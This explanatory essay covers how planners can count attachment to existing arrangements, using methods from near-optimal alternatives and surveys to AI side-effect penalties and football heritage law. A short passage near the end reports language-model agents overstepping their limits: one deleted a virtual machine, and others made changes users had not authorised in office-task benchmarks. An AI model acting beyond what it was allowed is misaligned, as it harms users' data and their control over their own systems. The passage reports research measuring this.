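A planner who sees people carry on as before therefore can't tell from that alone whether they prefer what they have or are biased towards it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that repeated choices in their own data don't prove bias, since some people may want the same thing every year. To tell which it is, the planner has to compare them with people choosing for the first time, as the Harvard study did, or ask for their reasons.

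### What to count, for how long, and for whom

An objection that comes only from status quo bias is no evidence that the change is bad, so a planner can leave that judgement out of the objective. But the objectors' distress is still real. Bostrom and Ord accept that people's emotional reactions are among the consequences of a decision, but cite evidence that people overestimate how long such reactions will last. A planner should therefore count the distress for as long as it can be observed, rather than for as long as people predict.

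Transition costs belong in the calculation once, and distrust of the process not at all.

Attachment needs a term that shrinks over time. Suppose that a change saves £3,000 a year and costs £5,000 to carry out. People's sense of loss is worth £4,000 in the first year, and each year a share f of it remains. After n years, the change has paid for itself if

3,000·n > 5,000 + 4,000·(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f)

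If three quarters of the loss remains each year, this happens in the seventh year. If the loss never fades, it never happens, because people lose £4,000 a year to save £3,000. The right decision can therefore depend entirely on f. A planner can estimate f by surveying the same people, including any who leave, several times during a trial.

If Scheffler is right that a tradition links people to their successors, then ending it also deprives those who would have joined later. That loss continues after everyone has stopped grieving, and nobody complains about it because the people affected never know what they missed. One practical sign of such a loss is whether the tradition still attracts newcomers. Children who take up their parents' football rivalry give a league a reason to protect it beyond the lifetime of its present fans. If nobody under 70 takes the market-day bus, the council owes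 a great deal to the dozen older people who do, perhaps a taxi every market day for as long as they want it, but it need not keep the route for ever.

The planner should look for these interests among everyone affected by the decision, including those who would gain. People who would lose something can name it, while those who would gain are often scattered or too young to vote. Asking both groups the same question, such as which timetable they would choose if they were starting afresh, removes some of the advantage the current timetable has from already being in place. The answers will leave out attachment to that timetable, so the planner has to count it separately and allow for how quickly it fades. This prevents a family's fondness for its present hours from counting twice, once as a preference and again as a reason not to change.

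## How omitted preferences can be brought back in

A planner who agrees that people's attachment to an institution should count still has to find out which features they value, and how strongly. Asking them for a list doesn't work well, because people often don't realise they value a feature until they are about to lose it. Researchers and lawmakers have tried several other methods.

### Choosing among nearly optimal plans

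An optimisation program usually returns one plan, although many others may score almost as well. *Modelling to generate alternatives* is a technique for finding plans that score nearly as well as the best one but look very different. For the bus line, it has two steps:

1. Find the route r* with the shortest average journey time, T(r*).
2. Find the route r that differs most from r*, subject to T(r) ≤ (1 + ε)·T(r*).

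The council chooses ε. For example, ε = 0.05 allows routes up to 5% slower than the best. Repeating the second step, and comparing each new route with all the earlier ones, produces a varied list for people to choose from.

Brill, Chang and Hopkins applied this idea to land-use planning in 1982. Their version searches for a plan that uses as few elements of the earlier plans as possible. They had in mind public problems that no formula fully defines, where a plan that scores slightly worse may be better in a way the formula leaves out. The planner doesn't need to know what the formula leaves out, because a pensioner can look at a map of each route and see whether it passes through the market square.

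Researchers have rarely shown such alternatives to the people who would live with them. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception in Longyearbyen, an Arctic town on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard that has closed its coal power station and now burns diesel. The researchers computed 56,050 workable energy systems, and in March 2024 they invited 126 residents, about 5% of the population, to design their own. Each resident moved five sliders that set spending on wind power, solar power, heat storage, hydrogen and imported green fuels. The sliders allowed only combinations that could supply the town reliably, and the screen showed how each choice affected costs, emissions, the view and the town's vulnerability to disruption.

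Few residents wanted the cheapest system. The median design cost 91% more than the optimum, and most people spent heavily on solar power and hydrogen storage, which were too expensive to be chosen on cost alone. Emissions were a priority for 69% of residents. But when the researchers asked how much extra cost they would accept, the median answer was only 15%. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that the cost on the screen may not have felt real, and that some residents may have expected the Norwegian government, which heavily subsidises the town, to pay. The designs are therefore better evidence of what residents liked than of how much they would pay for it.

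Some residents wanted to go back to coal, but the study had no slider for it because coal conflicted with Norway's climate targets. Coal mining had shaped the town's identity, so the study left out the option with the strongest claim to being a tradition. The reason for excluding it was good, but the results can't show how many people would have chosen coal.

The choice of ε can also exclude plans that preserve a tradition. Keeping hockey's rivals together adds only 0.1% to the shortest total, so that plan would qualify under almost any limit. But keeping baseball's two leagues adds about 19%, so fans choosing from plans within 5% of the shortest total would see only maps that broke up the leagues. Vågerö and colleagues mention a study which found that the United Kingdom's past energy choices had cost 9% to 24% more than the optimum, so a limit of a few per cent may exclude the kind of plan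 that societies choose in practice.

A long list of alternatives is also hard to compare. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) combines generating alternatives with multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores each option on several weighted criteria. This requires finding out how much weight each criterion should get.

### Asking what a feature is worth

In a *choice experiment*, people choose between options that differ in several ways, and researchers work out from the answers how they trade one thing against another. Suppose the council asks bus passengers whether they would keep the market-square stop if it added m minutes to the journey. A common model puts the share who say yes at

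1 / (1 + exp(a·m − c))

where a is the value of a minute and c the value of the stop. If 73% would keep the stop for 2 extra minutes and 27% would keep it for 6, then a = 0.5 and c = 2. The stop is therefore worth c/a, or 4 minutes. The council now has a number for the term that its formula left out. The ring road still wins, because it is 5 minutes faster than the old route, but only narrowly.

An average like this can hide the strong preference of a dozen pensioners who would accept an extra half-hour. Whatever the survey results, the council has to decide whether that preference should outweigh the mild preferences of many other passengers.

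Shi and Knox propose finding the weights more efficiently by choosing each question based on earlier answers. If the stop could be worth anything from 0 to 16 minutes, the planner first asks whether the passenger would accept 8 extra minutes to keep it. A yes rules out values below 8, and a no rules out values above 8. Four such answers narrow the range to 1 minute. With more features, each answer similarly removes part of the space of possible weights. No question revisits what an earlier answer has settled, so the answers can never contradict each other. The planner therefore won't detect when a tired or confused passenger would answer differently the second time.

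People may also answer strategically. A passenger who values the stop at 4 minutes has a reason to say it is worth 20 if she thinks the survey will decide the route and other passengers will bear most of the delay. She has a reason to understate its value if she thinks the council will charge people who use the stop. The Longyearbyen results are consistent with strategic answers, since residents chose expensive systems that they might not have to pay for, though they may just have given little thought to the cost. Honest answers also vary with the question, as when Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students valued an office more if they already had it.

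Some people refuse to name a price. A football supporter may say that no discount on her season ticket would make up for losing the club's badge. In the formula above, someone who would keep the stop however long the delay appears to put no value on time, which is surely wrong. Researchers who discard such answers may exclude the people who care most, but accepting the answers at face value lets one stubborn person block any change.

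It helps to find out why the person refuses. She may be bargaining, or she may object to the idea that the club could buy her consent. She may also value the particular badge in the way Cohen described, so that nothing else can replace it. In that last case, the planner can treat the feature as a possible constraint and calculate how much keeping it would worsen the result on the planner's objective. If the loss is as small as it was for hockey's rivalries, nobody needs to know exactly what the feature is worth.

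### Letting stakeholders build the rule

With a survey, the planner still decides what to do with the answers. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues describe a way for stakeholders to make the decision rule themselves. They tried it with a service that matches donated food with charities and sends volunteers to deliver it. Donors, volunteers, charities and the service's staff took part. *Power to the People?* (2022) includes the project among its examples of participatory design.

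Each participant built a model of their own views, either by choosing repeatedly between two possible recipients or by writing rules for scoring them. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the recipients, and the program combines the rankings with a *Borda count*, a voting method that gives points for each place. With three recipients, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

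Suppose five models rank three charities: one nearby, one in a poor area, and one that has waited a long time for a donation.

| Models | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two volunteers | Nearby | Poor area | Long wait |
| Two charities | Long wait | Poor area | Nearby |
| One donor | Poor area | Nearby | Long wait |

The charity in the poor area wins with 6 points, against 5 for the nearby one and 4 for the one that has waited. Only one model ranks the winner first, but none ranks it last.

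Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs, and that taking part improved the fairness of both the process and the resulting allocation. It also exposed inconsistencies in how staff had been making decisions. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that participation can bring a program's output closer to local values, and that people trust such tools more when they understand how and why the designers use particular data. The method is therefore a promising answer to distrust of the process. However, people who spend hours building a rule are likely to think well of it, so their approval is weaker evidence that it would satisfy everyone else.

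The result also depends on who has a vote. If the example above had two more volunteers with the same views, the nearby charity would win by 9 points to 8. Norway's two votes on video refereeing had opposite results because different people had a vote. An organiser can give each group a fixed share of the votes, but somebody has to choose the shares.

The models can also use only the information they receive about each charity. If that information consists of distance, poverty and the date of the last donation, they can't account for a volunteer's ten-year friendship with the cook at a shelter. Stakeholders can ask the designers to add a missing factor, but only if they think of it in time. *The Right to AI* adds that people tire of repeated consultation if it changes nothing.

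### Penalising side effects

AI researchers have looked for methods that don't require anyone to mention the feature. Their standard example is a robot that has to cross a room as quickly as possible. A vase stands on the shortest path, and nobody has told the robot to avoid it.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the robot receives

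r − β·d

at each step, where r is the reward for its task, d measures how far it has changed the world from some *baseline*, and β sets how much changes count. Suppose that walking round the vase costs the robot 1 point and breaking it brings a penalty of 5. The robot will walk round. If the same robot has to make an omelette worth 20 points, it will accept a penalty of 5 for breaking the eggs. A strict rule against irreversible changes would have prevented the omelette.

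Choosing a baseline is difficult. If the baseline is the world at the start, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt of a sushi restaurant so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, the robot has a reason to undo its own good work. It earns its reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by projecting both cases forward to catch delayed effects.

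They also had to decide how to measure a change. One simple measure is whether the robot can still return to the baseline, but this gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, is the loss in the robot's ability to reach each possible state of the world, averaged over all states. If the world is just two vases, each either intact or broken, there are four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two of them out of reach, a loss of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, a loss of 0.75.

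Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related measure, *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises changes in how well the robot could pursue a set of other goals. The first version needed many of these goals and worked only in tiny grid worlds. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later version needed only one goal, which the program learned for itself, and discouraged side effects in more complex environments.

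Serious problems remained. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that doing nothing is a dangerous baseline for a robot driving a car on a motorway. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment also removes the robot's reason to prevent later harm from its earlier actions. If it opens the front door on its way to the shops and the wind could then knock over a vase, it gains nothing by closing the door because it has already received the penalty. A measure of the size of a change, like Brixius's cap on the number of teams that change division, also doesn't distinguish bad changes from good ones.

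### Inferring preferences from an unbroken vase

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, try to find out which changes people would mind. They reason that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, which leaves evidence of what they want. If a vase is still intact in a room that someone uses every day, that person has probably been taking care not to break it.

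This evidence can be strong. Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times and the vase is still intact, although one of the two equally short paths to the door goes through it. If she didn't care about the vase, she would pick a path at random each time, and the vase would survive all five trips with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. If she did care, it would certainly survive. A robot that initially thought both possibilities equally likely should now be 32/33, or about 97%, sure that she cares.

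Shah and colleagues' program makes a similar calculation over everything Alice could have done before the robot arrived. It assumes that she usually, but not always, acts in line with her preferences. It then adds the inferred preferences to the robot's instructions. The researchers compared it with three other approaches in small simulated worlds:

| Situation | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
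|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A moving toy train on its path | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, without instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A train that needs a battery nobody mentioned | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A vase far from Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

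In the second test, the robot that avoids all change breaks the train at once to keep it in the same place. In the last test, Alice would never have gone near the vase, so its survival is no evidence of her wishes, and the robot that relies on inference walks through it. That robot avoids the vase if it doesn't assume that it knows where Alice started.

Shah and colleagues designed these tests to show how the method behaves, and they gave the program a good deal of help. They supplied the rules of each world and a list of features to consider, including the number of broken vases. Someone had therefore already identified the vases as a possible concern, though the program was not told whether they mattered.

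A follow-up paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), removed the need for a handwritten list by having the program learn its own features. The program worked with simulated moving bodies. From a single snapshot of a cheetah-like figure balancing on its front leg, including the speeds of its joints, it could work out how to reproduce the balancing. This is impressive, but inferring a movement from a pose is much easier than inferring what a city's residents care about from its bus map.

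### What the present state leaves out

Accidents also shape the present state. Lindner, Shah and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that assumed he had arranged the room to suit himself would conclude that he likes it messy. Similarly, a program that looked only at the NFL's 1970 map would have inferred a preference for groupings that came partly from a random draw.

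A more serious problem is that existing arrangements can be unjust. A program given only Boston's old timetable might infer that the city wanted black students to have more than their share of early starts. But an arrangement can reveal the preferences only of people who had some control over it, and the students who lost out had little power to change the timetable. Its survival is therefore no evidence that they accepted it.

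Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred preferences will usually favour keeping things as they are, even when the instructions call for change. They suggest the robot could tell Alice about the conflict and ask what she wants. For an institution, asking seems the best use of the method. Before changing anything, a planner could list long-lasting features and ask people about each one, without assuming that they want to keep them all. The list would include the messy room, and Bob could explain why it is messy.

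### Listing what an agent may change

Side effects are a practical problem now that language models operate real software. In tests for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 permanently deleted a virtual machine by mistake while working with a cloud-computing service. Some researchers now measure such errors against a list of what the user has allowed, so that they don't have to list everything the user might mind.

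*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects in 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as a side effect, apart from routine bookkeeping. A request to move one meeting, for example, doesn't authorise the model to send new invitations to people outside the company.

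Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that met the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%, and a check on task success alone would have missed these errors. But this figure includes ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first and the scoring counted the goal as met whatever it did. Among successful runs on clear requests, 4.1% had side effects.

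A list of permitted changes protects even features that nobody has named, because the model may not change anything else. Such a list works well for moving one meeting, but is harder to write for a new bus route or school timetable, where almost every useful change affects someone. A list short enough to protect everybody would leave the planner with almost nothing to change.

### Protecting football's heritage by law

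In April 2021, twelve of Europe's richest football clubs, six of them English, announced a Super League in which the founders would have permanent places. Clubs normally have to qualify for European competitions through their results each season. The new league was meant to give its members a more reliable income. But supporters were furious, and all six English clubs withdrew within days.

The *Football Governance Act 2025* gave England a football regulator and turned some of the supporters' wishes into legal constraints. According to Mondaq's *Football Governance Act becomes law*, the Act bars clubs from joining breakaway competitions such as the Super League. The table draws on section 49 of the Act and summaries by two law firms, HSF Kramer's *Regulating the beautiful game* and Anthony Collins' *Rewriting the rules*.

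| Feature | What the club needs |
|---|---|
| Badge and main home shirt colours | Reasonable steps to establish that most of its fans in England and Wales support a material change |
| Name | Approval from the Football Association |
| Sale of the home ground | Approval from the regulator |
| Entry to a new competition | A competition that the regulator has not prohibited |
| Ticket prices and future strategy | Consultation with fans |

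When deciding which competitions to prohibit, the regulator considers whether they would harm the heritage of English football, whether they would endanger existing competitions and clubs, and whether they are fair and based on merit. The regulator can therefore take heritage into account without anyone having to put a price on it.

The government's summary, *On Fans' Side*, says that a club can't change its badge, colours or name, or sell its ground, "without proper consultation". This understates the protection for the badge and colours, which a club can't change without evidence of majority support. It could also mislead supporters about the name, since the Football Association makes the final decision.

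When the Act became law in 2025, section 49 came into force only for specified purposes. By May 2026 the government was telling fans that their club's heritage was "now protected by law", according to a supporters' group page, CAS Trust's *What the Football Governance Act means for you* (2026). The duty to consult is also a condition for a full licence from the regulator. A club can first hold a provisional licence for three years, or longer if the regulator extends it, so it may take some time to find out how well the consultations work.

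The law's wording leaves room for a club and its fans to disagree about whether a redrawn badge is a "material" change, or whether an online poll counts as "reasonable steps". Fans who live abroad don't count towards the majority, and the law doesn't cover away colours. The majority test doesn't protect a devoted minority, but unlike an absolute ban, it lets supporters allow a new badge if they come to prefer one, so the law doesn't preserve a tradition after people have stopped caring about it.

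Owners had already tried to change most of the named features. Wimbledon moved to Milton Keynes in 2003, and Cardiff City's owner switched the home shirts from blue to red in 2012. Features that no owner has yet threatened are easier to overlook. A traditional kick-off time or the stand where the singing starts may matter as much to some supporters as the shirt, but neither has the same protection as the badge.

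### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What someone has to know or decide first | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Generating alternatives | How much worse a plan may score, and what makes two plans different | Traditions that cost more than the limit, and options left off the menu |
| Surveys and choice experiments | Which features to ask about | Features missing from the questions, and values people won't price |
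| Building the rule together | Who votes, and what information the rule uses | People who aren't there, and anything missing from the information |
| Penalising side effects | What to compare the world with, and how to measure change | Whether a change is good or bad |
| Inferring from the present | How people's actions could have produced it | Wishes that people had no power to act on |
| Legal protection | The name of the feature | Everything else |

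A constraint can protect only a feature that someone has named, so it works best after another method has found that feature. Penalties and inference need the least input from stakeholders, but so far they have worked mainly in simulations. They also can't distinguish a tradition from an old mistake without some human input. Surveys can show how much a feature matters once the planner knows about it.

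Generating alternatives is the most useful first step, because people then only have to recognise a loss. Boston's parents did so as soon as they saw the new times next to their children's schools. But the people who would lose something need to see the plans while there is still time to change them. For the bus line, the council could put the maps up inside the ten o'clock bus on market day.
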